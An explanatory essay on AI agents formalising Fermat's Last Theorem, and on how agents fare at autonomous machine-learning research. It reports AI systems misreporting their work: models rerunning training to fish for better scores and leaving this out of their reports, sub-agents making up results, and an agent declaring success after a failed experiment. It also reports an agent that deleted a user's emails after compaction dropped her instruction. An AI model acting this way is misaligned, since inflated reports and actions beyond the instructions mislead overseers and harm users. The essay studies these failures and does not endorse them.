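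Several early attempts failed. According to Anthropic, the agents had some success at first but quickly lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University lab whose members helped build Prove2Me, adds that the agents duplicated work. The agents could evidently prove theorems from the beginning, since the failed attempts supplied about 7% of the final proof's lines, excluding boilerplate.

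An agent that starts with an empty context window has to find out which statements already have proofs, which ones another agent is working on, and which ones the project still needs. It cannot read the whole proof, and any summary it reads soon goes out of date because dozens of agents are constantly finishing work.

Chen and colleagues describe two further problems that arise when many agents fill in the gaps of one large Lean project. A change to one file can force Lean to recompile every file that depends on it, and agents that edit the same files interfere with each other. Some earlier projects sent all changes through a single queue to avoid conflicts, but the queue became the bottleneck.

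### How Prove2Me keeps track of a project

Prove2Me separates each theorem's statement from its proof. Work on it goes roughly like this:

1. An agent posts a statement, consisting of the Lean code, the definitions it needs and a description in ordinary language. In place of a proof, the code has the word "sorry", Lean's placeholder for something missing. Nobody can edit a statement after its publication.
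2. If the statement is too hard to prove directly, an agent posts several smaller statements and a "proof-sketch", which is a complete proof of the large statement that takes the smaller ones for granted.
3. The platform records which statements each proof depends on. These links form a directed acyclic graph, meaning a network of arrows in which no path leads back to its starting point.
4. Another agent asks the graph which unproved statements are ready to work on, picks one and writes its proof in a separate file. The server checks this file against the statements it uses, without needing their proofs.
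5. Once every smaller statement has a proof, the platform automatically marks the larger one as proved. This can set off the same step further up the graph.

The graph replaces the part of an agent's memory that had failed. An agent that has just restarted can query it for the current list of open statements and get the same answer as every other agent. Anthropic found the graph particularly useful against "memory degradation" and for letting agents work in parallel. Finding the open statements under a theorem is a graph search, much like the GraphWalks tasks on which Claude Mythos 5 still lost accuracy at a million tokens. Here a database searched some 30,000 statements without mistakes of that kind.

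Because the statements and proofs are in separate files, a new proof doesn't require recompiling the work that relies on it. The descriptions make the collection searchable, and the platform instructs agents to search it before they post anything new. Reuse could save a lot of time. On the tenth day, an agent took two hours and sixteen minutes to finish a step that the team had expected to last weeks. It explained that a proof it had written two days earlier "already contained the hard representation theory in disguise".

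It's hard to say how much of the success was due to the platform. Anthropic's account compares failed attempts before the switch with a successful one after it, which suggests the platform helped but isn't a controlled experiment. Chen and colleagues report that six agents on Prove2Me formalised a textbook on bandit algorithms in 13 days and 151,000 lines, while an earlier project without the platform used 30,000 agent runs to produce 130,000 lines for another textbook. They acknowledge that the six agents also ran on newer models, so this comparison doesn't isolate the platform's effect either.

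### A theorem split between four agents

Chen and colleagues illustrate the method with a theorem that Hao Huang proved in 2019 to settle the Sensitivity Conjecture. A cube in $n$ dimensions has $2^n$ corners. Huang showed that if you pick any $2^{n-1}+1$ of them, one more than half, at least one picked corner has $\sqrt{n}$ or more picked neighbours. On an ordinary cube, any five of the eight corners must include one that is next to at least two of the others, because $\sqrt{3}$ is about 1.73 and the number of neighbours is a whole number.

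The proof uses the eigenvalues of a matrix, which are the factors by which it stretches certain vectors. Suppose that three agents each take one lemma:

- Agent A proves that a certain matrix $A_n$, with a row and a column for every corner, has the eigenvalues $\sqrt{n}$ and $-\sqrt{n}$, each of them $2^{n-1}$ times. Its entries are 1 or −1 where two corners are neighbours and 0 elsewhere.
- Agent B proves a general fact about symmetric matrices. If one shrinks such a matrix from $N$ rows to $m$ by deleting some rows and the matching columns, the largest eigenvalue of the smaller matrix is at least the $(N-m+1)$-th largest of the original.
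- Agent C proves that if a matrix of this kind describes a network, some point in the network has at least as many neighbours as the matrix's largest eigenvalue.

Agent D writes the proof-sketch. It keeps only the rows and columns of $A_n$ that belong to the picked corners, so $N = 2^n$ and $m = 2^{n-1}+1$, which makes $N-m+1$ equal to $2^{n-1}$. Write $\Delta$ for the largest number of picked neighbours that any picked corner has, $\mu_1$ for the largest eigenvalue of the smaller matrix, and $\lambda_k$ for the $k$-th largest eigenvalue of $A_n$. Then

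$$\Delta \;\ge\; \mu_1 \;\ge\; \lambda_{2^{n-1}} \;=\; \sqrt{n},$$

where the first step comes from Agent C's lemma, the second from Agent B's and the last from Agent A's. (The actual sketch also uses a small fourth lemma, which links the matrix to the cube.)

Agent D needs only the three statements, which take up a few dozen lines. It can write its part before the others have finished, and they don't have to look at the cube theorem. The same procedure works on any lemma that is still too hard.

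The danger is that someone builds on a false statement, as happened when agents formalised the theorem on Prove2Me. One agent's sketch relied on a lemma that was false because it lacked a boundary condition. After a second agent disproved the lemma, the first added the condition, and the corrected lemma completed that branch of the proof.

### Checking the pieces and the whole

In the Fermat run, other agents usually checked whether a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, but these reviewers also made mistakes. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma after arguing that a certain case worked. Another agent computed that case and found a counterexample before anyone had written a proof that used the lemma.

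Checking every proof separately does not quite establish the whole theorem, because if two proofs relied on each other, each would pass its own check but neither statement would be proved. After the platform marked the theorem as proved, one agent therefore told the project's readers to call it "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check". The team then recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform and built them as a single Lean project, which rests only on Lean's three standard axioms. Nanoda, an independently written Lean proof checker, also accepted everything.

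A second checker is useful because the first can have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that made Lean display a tiny bogus proof of the theorem as correct. It affected all stable versions up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers have since fixed it. Buzzard looked for such tricks in the agents' work. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, he had an agent flag every line that was neither a definition nor a proof, and it returned only about 100. He also compiled the proof himself and ran a tool that compares the theorem with a reference statement. He reported in *FLT* (2026), a post on his blog Xena, that "it checks out".

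No person or model had to read all 13 million lines to verify the proof. The final check is a computation that took nearly six hours on a machine with 96 processor cores.

### What working in pieces cost

About two weeks after the run, Claude assessed its own proof at Anthropic's request and was fairly critical. Roughly two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat a statement from another proof file word for word. About a fifth of all lines in these files duplicate material elsewhere, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. The platform's search evidently did not prevent all duplication, and it could not help much with the roughly 533,000 small lemmas inside individual proof files.

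Isolating each proof also made the text longer. The generated preambles that keep each proof's surroundings from changing make up 31% of it. The result is hard to maintain, too. When the team moved it to a newer version of Lean, 5,672 of the proof files needed individual repair.

A person who kept the whole project in mind would probably have noticed that the same lemma appeared 300 times and moved it to a shared file. An agent that sees one theorem at a time has less reason to do this. But some of the duplication comes from the platform, which is designed to keep proofs apart, rather than from the context window.

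### The repeat in November

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a second formalisation, completed without Prove2Me or a researcher's guidance. 1,000 agents running an early version of Claude Fable 5.2 finished it in 28.7 hours. They used a third as many output tokens as the first formalisation, and their proof was one-seventh as long.

The agents used two general-purpose tools to coordinate. Git, a system that programmers use to combine changes to shared files, stored the Lean code. Each agent worked on its own copy and submitted finished proofs to the main version, where a program checked them. A shared SQL database stored everything else, including who was working on what, notes for other agents and a log of finished work. The database can process many changes at once without mixing them up, which can help prevent two agents from claiming the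 same task.

One agent acted as the lead, with instructions to divide the problem and assign parts to the 999 helpers. The agents otherwise decided for themselves how to organise the work.

They had help at the start, however. Anthropic gave them the theorem and 59 intermediate milestones to prove, each with a one-line description. It also gave them the definitions that these statements use, a one-sentence sketch of the classical route, and 47 lemmas with proofs from the August run.

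| | August 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | dozens | 1,000 |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | about 6 billion | about 2 billion |
| Lines of Lean | 13 million | about 1.9 million |
| Million-token windows needed (estimate) | 195 | 28 |
| Shared record | Prove2Me's graph | Git and an SQL database |
| Human guidance during the run | occasional priorities | none |
| Intermediate statements at the start | none | 59 milestones and 47 proved lemmas |

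The savings in the table do not come from the newer set-up alone. The November agents also ran on a newer model. Choosing the right definitions and milestones is a large part of a formalisation, and these agents did not have to work out many of them. The set-up also did not work the first time. When the agents shared a single machine, more than half of the runs with 100 agents ran out of memory, disk space or processing power, and the team had to stop or restart them.

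The repeat does show that agents can manage without a platform made for mathematics. DAPLab had concluded from the first run that the environments agents work in "matter as much as the models themselves". The November agents' environment was also carefully built, but it was much more ordinary. In both runs, all the agents could query and update a shared record outside any agent's window. The agents needed this record because even the shorter proof would fill about 28 windows, and the average agent in November wrote some two million tokens.

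At an assumed price of $50 per million output tokens, the August run's output would cost $300,000, and input would add to that. Buzzard wondered whether Anthropic had spent more than the £1 million he received for his five-year project. Smaller results cost much less. Anthropic researchers took three days to formalise Vinogradov's three primes theorem, a classic result about writing odd numbers as sums of three primes, using Prove2Me and three personal subscriptions.

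### When small windows are enough

The work has to be split into pieces that each fit in a context window and leave room for reasoning. Since a step in a proof needs only the statement of an earlier result, not its proof, agents can work on all levels of a proof at the same time. Agents had finished much of the upper part of the Fermat proof before the lower part was complete. When they proved the last open statement, at 10 pm on 17 August, two of the deepest parts of the argument and Fermat's Last Theorem itself were complete within a minute.

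Each piece also needs an interface that states everything other pieces may assume about it. A Lean statement provides one, since everything it depends on is in the code. Few other kinds of research have anything so precise. For example, an engineer who reports that a sensor is "working normally" leaves out much that may matter later, and the next person cannot tell what was left out.

An interface written in Lean can be precise and still be wrong, because Lean checks that a proof fits its statement but can't check that the statement means what its author intended. Chen and colleagues cite an audit in which only about 43% of proved statements were faithful to the original. This matters less for Fermat's Last Theorem, which is a short statement about whole numbers that anyone can compare with the textbook version. A badly chosen definition in the middle might make the proof harder to finish,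 but it couldn't weaken the final result. A theorem whose own statement needs pages of definitions would require much more careful human review.

Finally, a verifier has to check each piece. Without one, even a very small error rate would almost certainly leave a mistake somewhere among 29,511 theorems.

Software often meets these conditions as well. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler in nearly 2,000 sessions for $20,000. The compiler can build the Linux kernel, which is a demanding test, though its code is small enough that it might almost fit in one of today's context windows. However, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared 180 set-ups on four benchmarks and found that more agents helped only on tasks that break into parts, and could make results much worse on sequential tasks with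 many tools.

Mathematicians used the same approach before AI agents did. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a project to formalise the prime number theorem using a "blueprint" that showed every statement and how the statements depended on one another. Software engineers with a few free hours at the weekend could volunteer for a single goal and, like the agents, did not need to understand the whole proof.

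### How much it matters that the proof was known

One can object that the agents only translated an existing proof. They followed a 1995 exposition by Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Richard Taylor, so mathematicians had already found the main ideas and divided the argument into major theorems. The model had probably also learned much of the surrounding literature in training. Excerpts from its reasoning often show it recalling results from particular papers, sometimes wrongly at first. One agent, for example, misremembered a number from the theory of quaternion algebras as 1, then corrected it to 2 after noticing that a standard formula did not fit.

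This is a strong objection where context windows are concerned. Splitting a proof in advance means guessing which intermediate statements are true and useful. For a known proof, the literature supplies most of these guesses. In new research, more of them will be wrong, and each wrong guess can invalidate the work that depends on it. The model also needs background knowledge, and its weights hold far less of it for an unexplored problem than for one of the most famous proofs in history.

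Still, the agents did more than copy. A printed proof leaves out most of what Lean requires, and they had to find tens of thousands of intermediate theorems to fill the gaps. They also sometimes departed from the published proof: when one approach to a step in Mazur's argument stalled, an agent found an algebraic one that avoided the obstacle. The run is good evidence that agents can plan and carry out a very long argument once they know its outline. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 is a better test of whether they can come up with one themselves.

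Buzzard gave a similar assessment on Xena. He wrote that mathematically the work "tells us essentially nothing", because he was already 99.9% sure that the proof was right and because the agents had followed the early literature. He was impressed that an AI system had formalised thousands of pages of that literature in 11 days. He expects that machines will soon check new research as it appears, expose arguments with missing steps and make refereeing far less painful.

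He also said that he still has plenty to do. He had promised to reduce the theorem to results from the 1980s, and the agents went further. But he had also promised to add the basic objects of modern number theory to Mathlib and to write a document in which people can explore the modern proof. The agents formalised an older proof, and Anthropic published it without comments because the agents' notes mixed mathematics with bookkeeping.

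## Agents that rely on notes, and their attempts at machine-learning research

The Fermat agents could restart repeatedly because each one needed only a precise statement and a list of open tasks. Most research has no such list. A scientist halfway through a project also has suspicions about why an experiment failed or which result looks too good, and may not have written them down. People disagree about whether an agent can do research without such suspicions. Machine-learning research is a good place to look for evidence because its experiments run entirely on computers, so lack of a body can't explain an agent's failure there.

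### A new temp every week

In *I don't think we are close to "AI scientists"* (May 2026), the journalist Timothy B. Lee compared an agent that restarts from its files to a temp agency that sends a different person every week. Each worker arrives with good general training, reads the predecessors' notes on Monday, and adds to them at the end of the week. Lee thinks this would work for receptionists or plumbers, who need little context from one appointment to the next, but would fail in jobs where a newcomer needs more than a week to get up to speed. As an intern at Google in 2010, he read for weeks before he could write the few lines of code that added a column to an internal database.

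The argument behind the comparison goes roughly like this:

1. People and language models both know things that they can't explain.
2. People constantly form new hunches from what they see. A model does this mainly during training, after which its weights stay fixed.
3. An agent on a long project periodically starts again with an empty window and keeps only what is in its files.
4. A hunch that the model can't put into words never reaches the files, so a restart erases it.
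5. Original insights often begin as hunches of this kind.
6. So people will have to do the deep thinking for at least the next few years.

Lee uses a small test to support the claim that models know things they cannot explain. He gave ChatGPT nine paragraphs of an essay he wrote in 2012 and never published. It confidently named him as the author but could not point to any phrase or structure that showed he wrote it. His evidence that insights begin as hunches is mostly his own experience as a writer, and he calls his conclusion "a strong hunch".

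Lee himself raises the reply that models are fast. A model can read a 100,000-word document in seconds, and the document's roughly 133,000 tokens would fill only 13% of a million-token window. An agent may also complete hundreds of rounds of reading, acting and writing in the time a person takes to complete one, so its notes can be very detailed. Lee accepts that thousands of rounds might solve fairly challenging problems. Speed largely answers his Google example, because much of what he had to learn was presumably in code and documents, but it doesn't help with anything that nobody wrote down.

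Another reply relies on in-context learning. The high scores on ATLAS suggest that a model can learn an unstated labelling rule from examples in a very long text. If an agent saves its raw data as well as its conclusions, the next session could therefore reread the data and form the same hunch. At GPT-6.2 Astra's price for cached input, rereading 250,000 tokens costs ten cents. But this only works if the hunch came from a few hundred thousand tokens of data. An intuition from two years of experiments would need far more than fits in the context window. Learning a labelling rule is also much easier than noticing something odd about an experiment.

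The claim that insights begin as hunches is the hardest to test. Science as a whole survives the loss of hunches, since each new doctoral student starts mainly from other people's papers, but students then have several years to develop hunches of their own. Lee's argument is therefore strongest for projects in which one mind has to retain a great deal for a long time.

### How agents carry work past the window

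Compaction, which replaces older text with a summary, is the simplest method. The model has to decide what to keep before it knows what it will need. Lee describes a woman who asked her agent to suggest emails to delete, but not to delete any. Compaction dropped the instruction not to delete, and the agent began deleting her emails in bulk.

If an instruction has a 98% chance of surviving each compaction, its chance of surviving 50 of them is $0.98^{50}$, or about 36%. A harness can prevent this loss by keeping the main instructions in a file and reinserting them after each compaction. This doesn't protect information whose importance only becomes clear later, such as a remark from the second day that matters on the fifth.

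Compaction is still much better than cutting off the oldest text. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) gives an example from one of the ARC puzzle benchmarks, whose official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and eventually dropped older actions too. Keeping the reasoning and using compaction raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public tasks from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. The two changes were made together, so it's unclear how much each contributed, but a poor memory set-up can evidently hide most of a model's ability.

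Notes saved in files persist between sessions, but they contain only what the agent thought worth recording, and they may not help in later sessions. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each had a scratchpad for lessons learned from a complex board game, but none of them played any better after 30 trials. This is about the most direct test of Lee's claim so far, since the models had experience and could write about it. They may also have drawn the wrong lessons, which better memory would not fix.

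Retrieval becomes useful once an agent has too many notes to read. A search program selects passages by matching keywords or comparing vectors, and puts only those in the context window. The agent has to know what to search for. The search may miss an old note that describes the same problem in different words, and it can return notes that look similar instead of the right one.

An agent can also give part of the work to a sub-agent, which is another copy of a model with an empty window. If the sub-agent reads 400,000 tokens of logs and reports back in 1,000, the main agent saves space in its own window but depends on the report being accurate. In the runs that Kirgis and colleagues studied, sub-agents made up or misrepresented results five times. The main agent had instructions to double-check their work and caught all five cases.

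All of these methods store text. Keeping a hunch that the model can't put into words would require changing its weights. In test-time training, the model attempts a single problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and a training step slightly adjusts the weights so that the next attempts are more likely to resemble the better ones.

Storing the changes takes little space. Engineers often leave a weight matrix $W$ as it is and train only a small correction to it:

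$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ is 8,192 by 8,192, it contains about 67 million numbers. If $B$ is 8,192 by 16 and $A$ is 16 by 8,192, together they contain 262,144, or 0.4% as many. A laboratory could therefore keep a separate correction for every project.

According to *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, a test-time training method called TTT-Discover improved graphics-chip code used in the protein-folding program AlphaFold in January 2026, beating the best human versions by more than 15%. The engineers who had set the task said the new code's strategy resembled the best human ones "but executed better".

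TTT-Discover could learn because a program can measure how fast code runs, but a vague feeling that a result is suspicious can't be scored that way. Test-time training also requires access to the model's weights, and training on one problem can damage the model's other abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. So test-time training is an exception to the claim that models can't learn after release, but so far it suits problems with an automatic score.

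### Four attempts at an autonomous paper

Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, had agents carry out four machine-learning projects with as little help as possible. Six agents running Gemini 2.5 Pro handled stages such as finding an idea, planning experiments and outlining a paper. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ran the experiments and wrote the text. Each agent saw a list of the project's files and chose which to read, so the files were the only information the agents shared.

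Three of the four attempts failed. In one, on teaching agents to coordinate with unfamiliar partners, the research agent never completed the experiments. Two others, on world models, which predict how an environment responds to actions, failed at the stage of evaluating the results. The fourth produced a paper, which found that a method for detecting jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules) can stop working on models with stronger safety training. Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors, accepted the paper along with 47 of the other 253 valid submissions. Three of the paper's four reviewers, including the only human, rated it a borderline accept.

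Trehan and Chopra describe six kinds of failure but do not classify them by whether the context window, the frozen weights or poor judgement caused them, so the last column below is an interpretation.

| Failure | Example | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Falling back on training data | Installing a familiar old library after an instruction to find the newest version | Frozen weights |
| Implementation drift | Replacing the planned method with a simpler one when training stalled at 1% | Judgement |
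| Loss of memory and context | Making up new settings instead of using those in the plan | Window and notes |
| Overexcitement | Declaring success after an experiment that had clearly failed | Judgement |
| Too little domain knowledge | Testing a hypothesis although the baseline scored 95% below its established level | Weights and judgement |
| Weak scientific taste | Running an experiment with a single random seed | Judgement |

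Trehan and Chopra also list the main failures for each project. Memory appears only in the list for the project that succeeded, possibly in part because only that project lasted long enough to need its oldest files. When the agent outlined the paper, it relied on recent results and didn't go back to the original idea, so the paper read like a list of experiments with no motivation. The main problems in the three failed projects were drift, habits from training and weak taste.

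They tried to fix the memory problems with a settings file included with every prompt and a log at the end of each session. This helped, but the agents then produced so many files that keeping them organised became another problem.

The problem with old libraries shows a limit of in-context learning. The correct instructions were in the context window, but when something went wrong, the agent often attributed the error to the library and went back to the version it had learned in training. Putting information in the window may not be enough when that information contradicts what a model learned in training.

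Four projects are too few to show how common each failure is. These models also date from 2025, and later tests used much stronger models and gave them more time.

### Two papers that the experts rejected

Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two papers and had the papers' authors grade the results. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not look up or remember the answers. One question was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a tabular model's input data no longer resemble the kind it was designed for. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional money for computing.

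On a scale from 1 to 6, the paper on personas got a 2 and the one on tables got a 1. The experts found the experiments poorly motivated, the conclusions unsupported and the writing almost impossible to understand. But the agents had done the engineering almost entirely alone, running hundreds of experiments and repairing rented machines that kept crashing. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made a prediction beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

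Some failures seem to come from the context window. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, and one agent never used the review that the researchers had bought for it. The agents acknowledged the rules early and later ignored them, which Kirgis and colleagues attribute to compaction. A conference could have rejected the papers without review for these failures, but they were not the experts' main objections.

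A software bug provided some evidence about forgetting by forcing one agent to restart from its files 14 times and the other only five. Kirgis and colleagues saw no difference in the quality of the agents' papers. The agent with more restarts scored lower, but the agents worked on different questions and both scores were close to the minimum, so the comparison is weak evidence either way. A better test would restart the same agent at different intervals on the same question.

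They also repeated the project on tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex harness, which had the model read a file of instructions on every turn. The model's experiments were again too small to support its conclusions, and it found nothing new, so forgetting instructions can't be the whole explanation.

Poor judgement explains more of the agents' failures. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The agent working on tables tried and rejected six approaches within 14 hours, mostly based on small tests. It then argued that no internal signal of the model could work. One of the experts, Viet Nguyen, called this argument a "proof by example".

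AI reviewers also gave both agents good advice, raising many of the same objections as the experts. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance across about fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They seem to have given a fatal objection about the data roughly as much weight as a minor complaint.

Forgetting the failed approaches might even have helped. Either agent could have given the question to a sub-agent that knew nothing about them, but they rarely did this, though they routinely used sub-agents for other tasks.

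It's harder to say what part the frozen weights played. A person who spends a week on failed experiments often understands the question better afterwards. David Africa, who graded the paper on personas, observed that the agent's hypotheses became narrower and less interesting with each one it discarded. Lee's argument predicts this, but a model that gives up on good ideas too early would show the same pattern. Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether to call the problem a lack of creativity, poor judgement or a tendency to stick to an early belief.

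The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had answered the same questions themselves, in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The team could not test Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic had limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research.

### Rediscovering a known method

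Epoch AI tested whether AI agents could invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper by human researchers (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had not seen the paper. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

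GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement. It also made training much slower, and with equal training time it achieved only 15%. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models reported better results than they had achieved. They repeated almost identical training runs and kept the best scores, which makes even a useless method look good. If scores vary randomly around the same average, the best of ten runs averages about 1.5 standard deviations above it. According to Owen and Bye, the models' reasoning shows that both recognised the problem. Fable 5 wrote that it was doing some reruns "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its report mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them. Bad memory can't explain the inflated results, because the models knew what they were doing at the time.

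The follow-up tests come close to separating knowledge from judgement. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably learned about SDPO in training. GPT-6 Astra rebuilt part of it and got the best score of any model. Fable 5.1 started implementing it but stopped after several disappointing experiments. The researchers also gave Fable 5 the full text of the SDPO paper. None of these models matched the original result, even though the idea was in their weights or context window.

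So missing knowledge was only part of the problem. Fable 5.1 in particular made much the same mistake as the agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied when it dropped a good idea after a few bad results. GPT-6 Astra's success also shows a slow form of continual learning. After its developers trained it on more recent text, it could use a method that its predecessor had failed to find. This works for published ideas, but not for an agent's own unwritten hunches in the middle of a project.

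### Choosing experiments better than experts

The results so far look bad for AI systems as researchers, but the best models already do better than people at a narrower part of the job, choosing experiments and interpreting the results. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested this separately from programming skill in *TasteVal*. The model describes an experiment in words, a fixed coding agent runs it and reports back, and the model decides what to try next. Human experts worked with the same coding agent under the same limits of 40 hours on one H100 graphics chip within 120 hours overall.

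The benchmark has eight tasks, such as selecting training data or fine-tuning a model. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and compared the models with the best attempt on each. Their main measure is the compute multiplier:

$$\text{multiplier} = \frac{\text{computing time the expert needed to reach a given score}}{\text{computing time the model needed to reach it}}$$

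The comparison uses the final score of whichever of the two did worse. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it would typically need about 17 hours to get as far as the best expert got in 40. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

Since December 2025 the multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months. Their final scores, regardless of the time they took, have doubled about every 14.6 months. The models' efficiency at reaching a given level of performance has therefore improved much faster than the level they can reach.

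This is fairly strong evidence against a broad version of Lee's argument. The models' weights did not change during these runs, so the models could keep what they learned from their experiments only in the context window and their notes. They still learned enough to beat specialists who could build up intuition as they went. The newer models' results also keep improving for longer. In the last 10 of the 40 hours, 43% of Fable 5.1's runs improved, compared with 21% of GPT-5's. But no run lasted longer than five days, so the test can't show what happens to hunches over months.

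It also confirms a weakness in the models' judgement. The best experts began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, so it had little basis for distinguishing real improvements from chance variation.

Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for new ideas by having a model compare 540 of the models' final submissions with the literature. None contained a new component, and neither did the human experts' submissions. Of the experts' submissions, 20% tuned a known recipe, 72% combined known parts and 8% changed a part. Most people, too, probably couldn't invent something new in a few days on one chip.

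Deeper inventions do happen in similar work. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* gives the example of Muon, a training algorithm that people developed in 2024 during a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Muon cut the record from 31.4 minutes to 24.9. When Prime Intellect had agents work on training speed without internet access, none found a fundamentally new method. In a similar contest for image recognition, *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Fable improved on the previous record method, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly adjusted settings such as the length of training. Fable and Opus 4.8 can both take in about a million tokens, so window size doesn't explain the difference between them.

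TasteVal's tasks provide a clear score after every experiment, which researchers often don't have. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore hid the scoring method in four of the tasks. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts had the score, so the comparison is also unfair to the models. But the drops are consistent with the other results, since the agents with the worst results had to decide for themselves what counted as a good answer.

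The difference between TasteVal and Epoch AI's test may also come from the standard of comparison. Epoch AI measured two models against a research team's published invention, while TasteVal used what an expert can do with 40 hours of computing. A model could easily beat the expert's work and still fall far short of the team's invention.

### Memory, model and judgement

Ríos-García and colleagues (2026) found that the base model explained 41.4% of the variance in scientific agents' success, while the harness, or scaffold, explained only 1.5%. The harness decides what to store and what to put back in the context window, so a better one would probably help a lot if forgetting were the main obstacle.

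These percentages depend on what the researchers compared. If all the harnesses handle memory about equally well, the choice between them will make little difference, even if a very bad one would ruin the results. This would be consistent with the ARC result, where the official harness discarded information the model needed. Once a harness handles memory adequately, a better model probably helps more than better notes.

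Kirgis and colleagues ran into the same difficulty when they had Fable 5 redesign their harness after the pilot runs. The model made sweeping changes based on a single example and did not fix the main problems.

Agents can also fail at long tasks without forgetting anything. In Ai2's *AstaBench update spring 2026*, the best agent often got 60 to 70% of the steps right on difficult projects, which ran from a research idea to working code and a written report, but it completed only 3% of them perfectly. Ordinary errors are enough to produce a figure this low. If a project has eight steps and the agent has an independent 65% chance of getting each one right, it will get all eight right in $0.65^8$, or about 3%, of its projects.

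For work that depends heavily on local context, the evidence is more encouraging than Lee's comparison suggests. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models tasks from their own organisation, Epoch AI, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65% by the standards Epoch applies to its staff. In February, AI had failed every task when a colleague tried to automate his own job. The two tests used different tasks, so comparing their results doesn't measure progress precisely.

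A model's ability to choose between research ideas is hard to measure because people disagree about which ideas are better. Anthropic built a test of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and estimates that human researchers agree with the test's preferred answers 77% of the time. Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time at its highest effort and 48% at low effort; random guessing would get 50%. More thinking evidently helps, and the proposals are short enough that memory hardly matters, so the remaining gap mostly reflects weaker judgement, or at least a difference from these researchers' preferences.

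### Lee's forecast seven months later

Lee predicted that people would be needed for deep thinking for at least the next few years, so results from seven months can't show whether he was right. The papers that the experts rejected are consistent with his forecast, although poor judgement explains the papers' failures better than lost hunches do. TasteVal is evidence against the idea that a model can't learn much from experiments while its weights stay fixed.

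AI may also speed up research a great deal without doing whole projects. OpenAI's research organisation logs 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human work, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. People can then remember what happened last month and notice when a project has gone wrong, which provides the continuity that agents lack.

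METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying how much AI helps with research and development at Anthropic. It estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly.

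Even a doubling would be compatible with Lee's view if people still supply the main ideas. Mathematics is a harder test of that view because agents have solved mathematical problems that generations of people had failed to solve.

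## The Riemann hypothesis and other theoretical results of 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859, and it was the best-known open problem in mathematics for most of the time since. The proof is a good test of the reply that theoretical research consists of text and calculation. If that reply is right, models should be able to produce results like this one in theoretical physics as well as in mathematics.

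### What the proof establishes

The hypothesis concerns the zeta function. For numbers $s$ with a real part above 1, it is

$$\zeta(s) = \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{n^s} = \prod_{p \text{ prime}} \frac{1}{1-p^{-s}}$$

The product on the right runs over the primes, so the function contains information about them. Mathematicians extend the function to the rest of the complex plane, where it equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. The Riemann hypothesis is that all of these other zeros have real part ½, and so lie on a single vertical line.

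The zeros determine how far the primes stray from their expected distribution. One way to measure this is

$$G(y) = \sum_{n \le y} \Lambda(n)\left(\frac{y}{n}-1\right) - y\log y + (1+\gamma)\,y$$

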